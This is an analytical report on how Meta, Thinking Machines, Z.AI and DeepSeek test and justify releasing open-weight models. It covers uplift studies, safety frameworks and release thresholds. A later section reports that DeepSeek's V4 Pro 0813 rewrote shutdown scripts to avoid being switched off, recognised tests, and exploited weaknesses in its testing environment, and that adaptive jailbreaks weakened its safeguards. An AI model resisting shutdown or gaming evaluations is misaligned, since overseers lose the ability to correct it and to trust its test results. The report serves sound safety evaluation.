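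## Meta's Llama papers, model cards and safety frameworks

Meta had been publishing the weights of strong language models for more than two years when OpenAI released gpt-oss. Its safety reporting became much fuller between the first LLaMA model in February 2023 and Llama 3 in July 2024, then much thinner with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta did not report testing what any of these models could do after someone had removed their safeguards. It promised such tests in April 2026, the same week it launched a closed flagship model.

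### A leak, then a public download

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It gave the files only to researchers it had approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and after that anyone could copy them over BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to take down copies but kept its approval system, and told reporters that this system balanced responsibility with openness.

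Later that March, a Stanford University team spent less than $600 training the smallest model on 52,000 examples to make an assistant called Alpaca. The team published its recipe, which worked just as well for people who held the leaked files.

In *LLaMA* (2023), Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported how often the models produced toxic or biased text and repeated common falsehoods. They didn't test whether the models could help with weapons or hacking, which few developers did at the time, and they didn't discuss the consequences of a leak. Meta gave the weights only to approved applicants, so it could tighten access at any time by refusing new ones, but a leak made the release permanent. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what risk assessment the company had done.

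A month after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 publicly under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Before the release, more than 350 people had tried to make the models misbehave. Some of them tested whether Llama 2 could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The Llama 2 paper summarised those tests in one sentence, which described the findings as marginal and said that Meta had dealt with them. The paper also warned that Meta's testing had not covered every situation and could not do so, and it asked developers to run safety tests on their own products.

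The Llama 2 paper does not discuss what Meta would do about a danger it discovered after release. But Meta held back one of the four sizes, the 34-billion-parameter model, because it had not had enough time to test it with hostile prompts. This is the clearest case in the Llama papers of Meta treating testing as something to finish before release. The delay had little effect, since the next month Meta published a 34-billion-parameter coding model built from the withheld version.

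Meta also published each Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 model in two forms, a chat version with safety training and a base version without it. A person who wanted a Llama model without refusals therefore didn't have to remove the safety training. Base models are awkward to use because they continue a text instead of following instructions, but the Alpaca project had shown that fixing this was cheap.

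### Llama 3 and its tests on people

Llama 3 had the most thorough safety report of any Llama model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is about 90 pages long and covers models with up to 405 billion weights. It includes two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

The hacking study used 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. They first attempted a simulated break-in using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta compared how many stages of the attack they completed each time and found no significant improvement in either group.

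To test whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan for a fictional attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers loaded in advance. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3 overall, or for either weapon type or model size separately, and concluded that there was a low risk that the release would make such attacks more likely.

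These studies give more direct evidence than a multiple-choice test because they measure what people manage to do. Giving the model the scientific papers was also a good choice, since a determined user would do the same. But finding no significant uplift doesn't show that there was none. With 31 people in each group, a comparison like the hacking study has a good chance of missing any improvement smaller than about half a standard deviation. Meta said it had checked that the weapons study was large enough, but it didn't report the number of teams or their scores, so nobody else can tell how large an effect the study could have missed.

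Meta did not describe removing the model's refusals before either study, or training it further on weapons or hacking. The results therefore apply to Llama 3 as Meta released it. If the model declined to help some of the teams, its refusals would have counted as a lack of ability, as happened with the original gpt-oss on OpenAI's written biology questions.

The failures in a third test are harder to explain as refusals. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's companion paper on hacking, the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models worked alone through a simulated ransomware attack, issuing commands to break into a Windows server with known flaws. Both were good at finding open ports and services on the network and moderately good at spotting vulnerabilities, but neither exploited one successfully, in 20 attempts by the smaller model and 23 by the larger. The models were willing to try, so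 this is fair evidence that they lacked the skill in the summer of 2024, but it still doesn't show what further training could have added.

### Llama Guard and other separate tools

Meta relies heavily on protections that it publishes alongside its models. The best known is Llama Guard, a smaller language model that labels user prompts and the main model's answers as safe or unsafe, so that a product can block the unsafe ones. The Llama 3 paper reports that adding Llama Guard 3 cut the rate of harmful answers by about 65% on average but also made the system refuse more harmless requests.

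*CYBERSECEVAL 3* recommends that cloud companies hosting Llama 3 run Llama Guard 3 to identify, log and block requests for help with cyberattacks. This helps hosts keep criminals off their servers, but a criminal with a private copy will leave the filter out. Meta's licence also forbids using the models for weapons or hacking, but Meta can't check whether someone with a private copy complies.

Meta wrote in the Llama 4 model card that developers should not deploy such models in isolation and should add guardrails as needed. Meta also advertises guardrail tools on its Llama 4 page as system-level protections that anyone can use. A safety report therefore needs to give separate scores for the weights alone and for the weights with a filter, as Meta did for Llama 3.

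### Llama 4 arrives without a paper

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. It published the weights, a blog post and a model card, but no technical paper like the one for Llama 3. Meta doesn't seem to have explained publicly why.

The card listed three areas of special concern, according to the extract kept by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies: child safety, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. For cyberattacks, Meta described its method in general terms and concluded that the models posed no risk of plausibly enabling a catastrophe. For chemical and biological weapons, it said it had run expert-designed tests but did not give the findings. In the card, Meta gave no test scores in either area and did not say who took part or what it compared the models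 with. It also did not mention any attempt to remove the safeguards through further training.

Meta may well have done more testing than it described, and Llama 4 was a disappointing model that probably added little risk, but readers could not check either point from the card. The contrast with Llama 3 is still odd, because the Llama 4 models were the first that Meta released after publishing a safety framework.

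Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a yearly scoring of how much AI developers disclose, was based largely on the Llama 4 card. Meta scored 31 out of 100 in 2025, down from 60 for Llama 2 the year before, though the drop partly reflects Stanford's harder criteria. In January 2026, nine months after Llama 4's release, *The Llama 4 Herd* gathered the technical details in one document, but the safeguards and evaluations it reviewed were already public.

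Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to improve some of its published benchmark scores, and that the version people could download did not perform as well, according to Fortune (2026). On LMArena, where users vote between anonymous answers, the special version of Maverick ranked second and the public one 32nd. People could discover this because they had the weights, which is a point for openness. The gap between the versions is also a reason for a safety report to state exactly which version the developer tested.

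The card, in the copy hosted by NVIDIA, comes closest to addressing permanence where it describes Llama 4 as a "static model" and adds that Meta may release better versions as it learns from users. It doesn't discuss what would happen to earlier versions if Meta found a serious fault in them.

### Two safety frameworks

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the text as *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing models with "critical" risk, not release those with "high" risk, and release those with "moderate" risk.

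Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it in April 2026. The new framework added a third subject, loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It also changed the action for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This change is smaller than it sounds, because the first version also let Meta release a model after reducing its risk. A model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is a lower bar than the previous main standard of whether it would "uniquely enable" one.

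The 2026 framework sets a stricter test for open weights than for ordinary hosted access. Meta chooses which attackers to plan for, and how to draw out a model's abilities, based on how it intends to release the model.

| Planned release | Attackers considered when testing safeguards | How Meta measures hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Not specified | The base model |
| Meta's apps or an ordinary API | People who can only send prompts, using the best known tricks | The model with helpful tools and software around it |
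| Public weights, or an API that allows fine-tuning | Also people who can train the model further | All of the above, plus fine-tuning |

Before releasing weights, Meta also promises to train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. This is essentially worst-case testing, and it applies equally to a hosted model that customers can fine-tune. The rule depends on what outsiders can change, which is a better dividing line than whether the weights are public. But Meta's reasoning leaves out permanence: it uses irreversible harm to decide which catastrophes the framework covers, and never states that released weights can't be recalled.

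The framework is also unusually specific about hacking. Meta first tests a model on simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta treats the model as high-risk and won't release it without first running harder tests. In one of these, the model must carry out a complete attack on a company-sized network without setting off any standard alarm.

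Ten attempts is a sensible limit for a hosted service that watches for abuse, and a less sensible one for weights. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of challenge 5% of the time, and that each attempt is independent. Its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% in ten attempts, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% in a hundred.

Meta would rate this model moderate or lower, but someone running it at home could succeed nearly every time, given patience and a target that allows a hundred attempts. The challenges are easy, so solving them doesn't make a model dangerous. However, the limit on attempts is the same for hosted and downloadable models, even though people who download a model can make more attempts.

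The framework's biology example is an even weaker guide to open release. It requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to trick it into answering. Meta says it may raise these figures in riskier settings and that safeguards on open weights should withstand retraining, but it gives no figure for how many refusals must survive. Refusals are so fragile that a high-risk model would probably fail any such requirement if Meta applied it seriously.

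#### Comparing with a world without AI

The framework uses an unusual baseline for marginal risk. Meta plans for a catastrophic outcome only if nobody could cause it today with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta therefore can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's model already creates it, which helps prevent risk from building up over a series of models that each add a little. The framework's definition of uplift studies, however, gives the control group existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet, so the measured benefit of Meta's model would shrink as other companies' models improved. Meta doesn't explain how it would reconcile the two baselines, and the decision on a borderline release could depend on which one it chose.

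#### Reports and monitoring

Meta committed to publishing a "preparedness report" for each open or closed frontier release, with its test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. If it later opens a closed model, it will update the report "promptly". Meta can meet both commitments by publishing the report with the weights or after them, so the framework gives outsiders no right to comment while Meta can still change its mind.

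Meta's framework says little about the limits on what Meta can observe after a release. Meta promises to monitor for malicious hacking "across our products", which leaves out private copies. For chemical and biological risks, it says it will keep checking after deployment whether its safeguards work, and it defines deployment to include releasing weights. It also says that observing models in use is necessary to keep the framework up to date, and lists better monitoring as a subject for future research. The framework would be more honest if it stated that Meta can't observe private use of an open model.

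### Meta's case that openness is safer

Zuckerberg set out the argument most fully in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models should cause less accidental harm because many people can examine them. On deliberate harm, he asked what a model adds to information that anyone can find with a search engine. He also expected large institutions, with far more computing power, to use the same models to hold small groups of bad actors in check. He added that keeping weights secret might not stop hostile states, which are good at stealing them.

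The LMArena episode gives the first point some support, and Meta repeats it in the 2026 framework, noting that outsiders can inspect open models independently. But that scrutiny comes after the release. The second point is the marginal-risk argument, which holds as long as the model is no better than a search engine. Meta's uplift studies tested that condition for Llama 3, as the argument required.

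The argument about large institutions works better for some threats than for others. A company with more computing power can find and fix security flaws in its software before an attacker finds them. It's much less clear what a hospital or government would do with extra computing power on the day somebody released a dangerous virus.

Meta's other reasons have little to do with safety. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the company's first framework, stressed that free access to expensive technology encourages competition and innovation.

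In August 2026, Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* restated the philosophy in political terms, calling the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejecting the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions should control it. If concentrated power is the main danger, the permanence of released weights is partly an advantage, because neither Meta nor a government can later take the model away from the people who hold it. This is the most direct answer to the argument for heavier reporting, since it treats irreversibility as a benefit. How convincing it is depends on how one compares the danger of a few powerful owners with that of many unsupervised users. Even someone who fears the owners more would want to know what a model can do before everyone has it, and for that person the only drawback of testing is a delay.

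### Which models Meta still opens

Meta no longer releases the weights of all its strongest models. Zuckerberg signalled this change in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg still promised open models in the same family.

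Money is another likely reason. The 2024 letter argued that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. Fortune (2026) observed that Llama had brought Meta influence while rivals earned more from selling access to their closed models. Meta has since started offering its Muse models through its own API.

Meta moved back towards openness on 10 August 2026, when it released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg said the reason was competition with China, and he called for lower American barriers to open models to help them compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

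Meta released the promised weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. It had already released a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, in early September, and would not say whether it would open that model's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Three days before the open release, it also launched Muse Wonder, which it rated above Muse Spark Open, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Opening a model that is a version or two old lets Meta learn something about how people use it before taking the irreversible step. It also protects sales of the newest model, so the delay alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

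*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) is the first of Meta's announcements of strong open models to mention extra precautions taken because the weights are public. Meta said that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it had therefore given the model additional safety training. It reported strong results across the risks it measured and said the model met the release thresholds of its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, evidently a successor to the April document.

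PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning the model on the same day. Honest developers need these tools, but someone could also use them to undo the extra safety training. The April framework would have required Meta to try such retraining itself before the release, but the announcement doesn't mention whether Meta did.

Meta put detailed results in a model card on the day it released the open model and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Its long report on the closed Muse Spark, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, came out in April and covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, along with how the company decided to launch. Some of that work presumably carried over to the open model, which came from the same family. But Meta released the open weights, which it cannot withdraw, before the full report on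 them, although it had about nine weeks between promising the weights and publishing them.

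## Release conditions at Thinking Machines, Z.AI and DeepSeek

Three other developers attached conditions to publishing weights in the second half of 2026. Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released two models in July after concluding that they added little to what people could already download. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with vetted security partners. In December DeepSeek wrote general rules for deciding which of its future models the public may download, but the file containing them was gone from its website by the next day.

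### Thinking Machines and Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small, which the company describes in the essay as recently released. Meta left the permanence of release out of the reasoning in its 2026 framework, but Thinking Machines puts it near the top of its own, writing that "release is irreversible" and that publishing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path.

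To judge whether the model is safe, the company considers which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can obtain it, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The company also considers whether the "ecosystem" is ready, for example whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress. Readiness can improve, so a model the company holds back today may be safe to publish later. The company's rule is to choose, at each step, the most open option the evidence supports.

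For Inkling, Thinking Machines didn't consider the two models to be among the most capable, so it relied mostly on marginal risk, asking whether publishing them would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It thought a finding that they were no more capable was necessary but not sufficient, because Inkling handles images and audio as well as text and is built for customisation, and either feature could make an existing harmful ability easier to use. This was a broader question than OpenAI asked about gpt-oss, whose marginal risk OpenAI judged by test scores alone. But Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling doesn't meaningfully broaden access to dangerous abilities because models of comparable or greater strength are already downloadable, which doesn't address ease of use.

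#### What the company tested

Thinking Machines ran three sets of its own tests. The first covered weapons and hacking, and tested both the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of misuse, including tasks in which the model uses software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Thinking Machines reports that the results of all three were in line with those of other open-weight models.

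Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

The company's one-sentence summary of the four testers' findings applies two standards. It says the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The second standard is low, because Inkling could meet it with poor safeguards if those of existing open-weight models were equally poor.

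The company wrote that refusals can't count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. To simulate an attacker, it then trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. The variants gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines' test was lighter than OpenAI's, though the company calls it a study of worst-case capabilities. By its own account, Thinking Machines trained the variants only to obey, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking. The test therefore measured what the model could do without refusals, but not what a determined group could add with further training. This may not have mattered much for Inkling, since further training added little to gpt-oss's score on OpenAI's written biology questions once the refusals were gone.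 It would matter more for a model close to a dangerous level, where a few points could decide whether the model reaches it.

Thinking Machines gives no scores in the essay and doesn't name the models it used for comparison, so a reader can't tell how close Inkling came. "Comparable" could mean slightly behind the best downloadable model or slightly ahead of it. The best reason the essay gives to believe the conclusion is the names of the four testers. This is a fairly good reason, since FAR.AI and Apollo Research have reputations to lose, but Thinking Machines wrote the summary of their work.

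#### A plan for stronger models

Thinking Machines expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier, and it outlines a staged release for that point. Trusted defenders would first use a hosted version to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would have monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Thinking Machines says that a model need not complete the sequence, and that moving to the next stage should depend on what the company learns. For Inkling, the essay describes early access only for the four testers.

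The fine-tuning stage is the unusual one. Customers of Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, can train a hosted model on their own data and with their own training methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company concedes that this lets people do more harm than a service that only answers prompts, but it can still monitor customers and cut them off. A stage like this would also let outside testers measure what further training brings out, which ordinary hosting doesn't. (Thinking Machines sells Tinker, so it also has a commercial reason to recommend the stage.)

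Nobody could yet use the plan to decide a real case. Thinking Machines calls it "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and candidly lists what is missing. It hasn't decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, which changes should pause the process, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. Without these details, an outsider would have little basis for saying that the company had broken its own rule. Thinking Machines promises a fuller framework with stop conditions.

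### Staged access to GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3, a model from August 2026, in stages. It gave vetted security partners access first, then offered wider hosted access, and finally released the weights publicly, the only irreversible step. This order fits the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI.

Security partners are a sensible first group for a model that is good at hacking, because they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers get the model. They are much less likely to notice that a model gives good advice on growing a virus, so a staged release that begins with them tests only for the hacking danger.

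A head start also helps more against some attacks than others. It lets defenders fix existing flaws, but software companies keep publishing new security fixes, and each one shows attackers where the old flaw was. GLM-5.3 exploited such fixes in the October 2026 study of Firefox, and early access in August could not have prepared anyone for a fix written in October. The defence against this kind of attack is to get updates to users faster, for as long as copies of the model exist.

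### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk in the transparency section of its website. 程 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology site Zhidx, gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek begins by restating its commitment to open weights. It argues that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model, let users keep their data on their own machines, and reduce dependence on a few providers.

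#### Two approvals

DeepSeek assesses the risks of offering a model through its website and API separately from the risks of releasing downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that clearing a model for hosted use therefore doesn't clear its weights for release. DeepSeek's reason is that it loses control over a model once the weights are public, which in effect makes the release irreversible.

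#### Tests in four areas

DeepSeek tests each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying people who make important decisions. In each area DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business newspaper Yicai, distinguishes a model that can deceive people and is inclined to from one that can but isn't.

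If DeepSeek plans to publish a model's weights, it repeats the tests with its service-level filters switched off, which Chinese reports call testing without guardrails. This is better than testing only the hosted product because it tests the model as a downloader first receives it. But it falls well short of worst-case testing, because the model keeps its safety training and the published accounts of the policy don't mention any attempt to train it further for harm. A model could pass this test by refusing a question about nerve agents, even if it were capable of answering.

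#### Three levels

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API, and uses the result to assign a level from L1 to L3. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area and ignores the overall benchmark ranking. A model that is mediocre in general but excellent at hacking is therefore still rated on its hacking ability.

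| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without filters, and consideration of a phased release; approval by the ethics committee |
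| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | An analysis showing that the remaining risk is below the red line by a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; approval by the ethics committee |

(程 lists the tests without filters as a condition for L2. Other accounts, including TechNode's, say that every candidate for open release must take them.)

A model's level depends on how it compares with other models, as some invented scores show. Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 60 on a hacking test and the leading closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model is at L1 if it scores 55, L2 if it scores 70 and L3 if it scores 85. If a rival then publishes weights that score 75, the DeepSeek model with 70 drops to L1 although its abilities haven't changed. If a closed model then reaches 90, the DeepSeek model with 85 drops from L3 to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to show a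 safety margin. The first drop makes sense as a judgement of marginal risk, because people can already download something better. The second is harder to defend, because nobody can download the closed model.

DeepSeek uses the levels to decide how closely to examine a model, and is supposed to use the red lines to decide whether to release the weights. It takes the red lines from a risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), by the Chinese news site 观察者网. Each of the five kinds of red line depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and which ability would let them cause the harm. Unlike the levels, the red lines don't change when a competitor releases something.

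As DeepSeek's policy has been described, the company does no red-line analysis at L1. If another company had already published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could do only the ordinary assessment before releasing a slightly weaker model that also crossed it. This might add little harm, since the stronger model is already available. The harm might be greater if DeepSeek's model were much cheaper to run, as V4-Pro was in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. A comparison of ability alone does not include price.

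One requirement helps address this weakness. For every danger it identifies, DeepSeek has to record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its source, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. Few developers' policies include cumulative contribution, which addresses the build-up of risk over many small releases. It is unclear how DeepSeek would estimate this, and the company can only count the steps it knows about.

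#### Who decides, and what they write down

DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve any release of weights at L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the company also keeps the people who evaluate a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release. That separation is useful, but the committee above both groups consists of employees, including some from the product team.

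If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release. It can pause, choose a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. Besides the usual details of architecture, licence, training data and known limitations, each card must state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. If DeepSeek follows this, its model cards will explain release decisions that many developers leave unexplained.

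Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek must keep traceable written records of the safety margin at L3, but these records are internal. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the evidence for the models that most need outside checking. OpenAI likewise kept its biology thresholds for gpt-oss private. Some secrecy is reasonable, but no reported part of the policy requires DeepSeek to show the analysis in confidence to a government institute or an auditor.

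After a release, DeepSeek will follow press reports and research about its models and take user feedback. With open weights, there isn't much else it could do.

#### The missing file

观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website. It published pictures of the transparency page from both days and described the policy from copies saved by others. The website gave no reason for the removal. Some developers had taken the policy as a sign that DeepSeek would stop opening its models, but 观察者网 thought they had misread it.

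ChinaTechNews published its account on 5 December and described the policy as if it were still in place, without mentioning the removal, so its article isn't evidence that the file had come back. DeepSeek may have taken the file down to correct it, or may have reconsidered the policy. Until it says which, the policy is best treated as what DeepSeek was prepared to promise on 3 December. People can still read copies of the removed document, just as they could still run copies of a withdrawn model.

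### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813

Shortly before, DeepSeek had paid for an outside assessment of one of its existing models, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI published the assessment on 25 November, almost 15 weeks after the model came out in mid-August. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests for a fee agreed beforehand, whatever the result, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms are stronger than METR's for gpt-oss, which required OpenAI's approval of METR's text.

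Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best closed models in all five areas it tested, counting biology and chemistry separately. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as fixing failed laboratory experiments. It was less capable of covert manipulation than the April version. It was also much more likely than the April version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely to do so than the other models.

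#### With filters and without them

The model's safeguards were weaker than its abilities would suggest. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to its answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The two ranges cover different risk areas, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the guardrails clearly provided much of the protection. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with the guardrails, but broke safety rules much more often without them.

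In the shutdown test, Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts, apparently to avoid being switched off, in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. A developer that tested only its hosted service would report the 12% rate, but someone who downloads the weights and adds no filter gets the model with the 40% rate.

The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, so neither figure means that it is about to escape. Concordia AI also warns that the model often seemed to recognise this type of test, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or might treat the script as part of a puzzle. The difference between the two set-ups is more informative than either number, since the same doubt applies to both.

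#### Limits of the assessment

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro only through the API, sending prompts without retraining the model. This was an odd restriction, because the weights were the reason to worry about V4 Pro, and the tests didn't cover what people could make of the model with further training. Concordia AI did check the logs for refusals on ability tests, which avoided the common mistake of counting a refusal as a lack of skill. It also checked whether the model had seen the benchmark questions in training and whether it took shortcuts. It found a few shortcuts, along with some tendency to search for the answers or exploit weaknesses in the testing environment.

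Concordia AI helped write the red lines that DeepSeek adopted a week later, and it wrote a different framework with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models. These ties don't show bias, and the agreement on fees and vetoes is a serious protection. But few organisations in China do this work, and the one that examined DeepSeek's model also helped write the standard for judging the next one.

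Concordia AI's results can also be used to test DeepSeek's levels. If V4 Pro 0813 was below the strongest open-weight model in every area, it would be at L1 throughout, and DeepSeek could publish a model like it after the ordinary assessment. But Concordia AI's central warning was that a less capable model isn't necessarily safer to deploy, particularly without external guardrails. DeepSeek's tests do cover a model's tendencies, so its staff would see a result like the 40%, but the levels as reported wouldn't require them to do anything more.

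### Who could object, and when

Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations access before it published the weights. They covered weapons, hacking, vulnerable users and loss of control, and could have told the company to wait. It isn't clear from the essay whether they saw the final decision or were free to publish a disagreement, and the public read the company's reasons only after the release. Z.AI's partners and hosted users could use the model before its weights were public. This can be better than having a report on it, because users can look for things the developer didn't test, but they could look only for what the hosted version would show.

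The fullest outside evidence on V4 Pro 0813 came after the weights had been available to download for months. It could still help businesses decide whether to add filters and influence DeepSeek's next model, but it came too late to affect the release. Part of the warning wasn't new, since FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle, as Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Other Chinese developers have arranged outside testing earlier in the process. Stan reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before releasing it.

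DeepSeek's policy would have the company run its own checks earlier, but a committee of employees would still hold the power to object. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep commitments they set for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The committee will face that conflict when a model is finished, a rival is about to publish, and only an internal document prevents release. DeepSeek will show the public the model card only when it releases the weights.

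The separate approvals give DeepSeek an easy way to improve its safety reporting. Once a model passes the first approval, DeepSeek can offer it as a hosted service while considering the second. During that interval, the company could publish the model's level, its test results and the company's reasons without delaying users' access. Outside experts would have a few weeks to criticize the case for releasing the weights while DeepSeek could still act on what they found.

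## What happened after release, to open and closed models

Outside experts rarely see the safety evidence for an open-weight model before the weights come out. Supporters of openness argue that a modest safety report at release may be enough, because thousands of people with a copy will find more over the years than a developer finds in a few weeks of private testing. Since 2024, outsiders have found flaws, often within weeks, but the flaws mostly remain in the copies that people already hold.

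### The case for public scrutiny

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the best statement of the argument that openness can make AI safer. It reports on a meeting that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. The more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who took part concluded that openness can help because independent people can scrutinise models, many groups can build protections for them, and more cultures get a say in what counts as harm.

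Someone who has the weights can rerun the developer's tests to check the published scores, run tests the developer didn't think of or preferred not to run, and look inside the model while it works. A customer of a hosted service sees only what the company chooses to return. This can hamper even simple measurements, such as how well a model separates harmful text from harmless text. Testers often need to know how confident the model was in each judgement, and François and colleagues note that some hosted models, including GPT-4, don't provide those probabilities.

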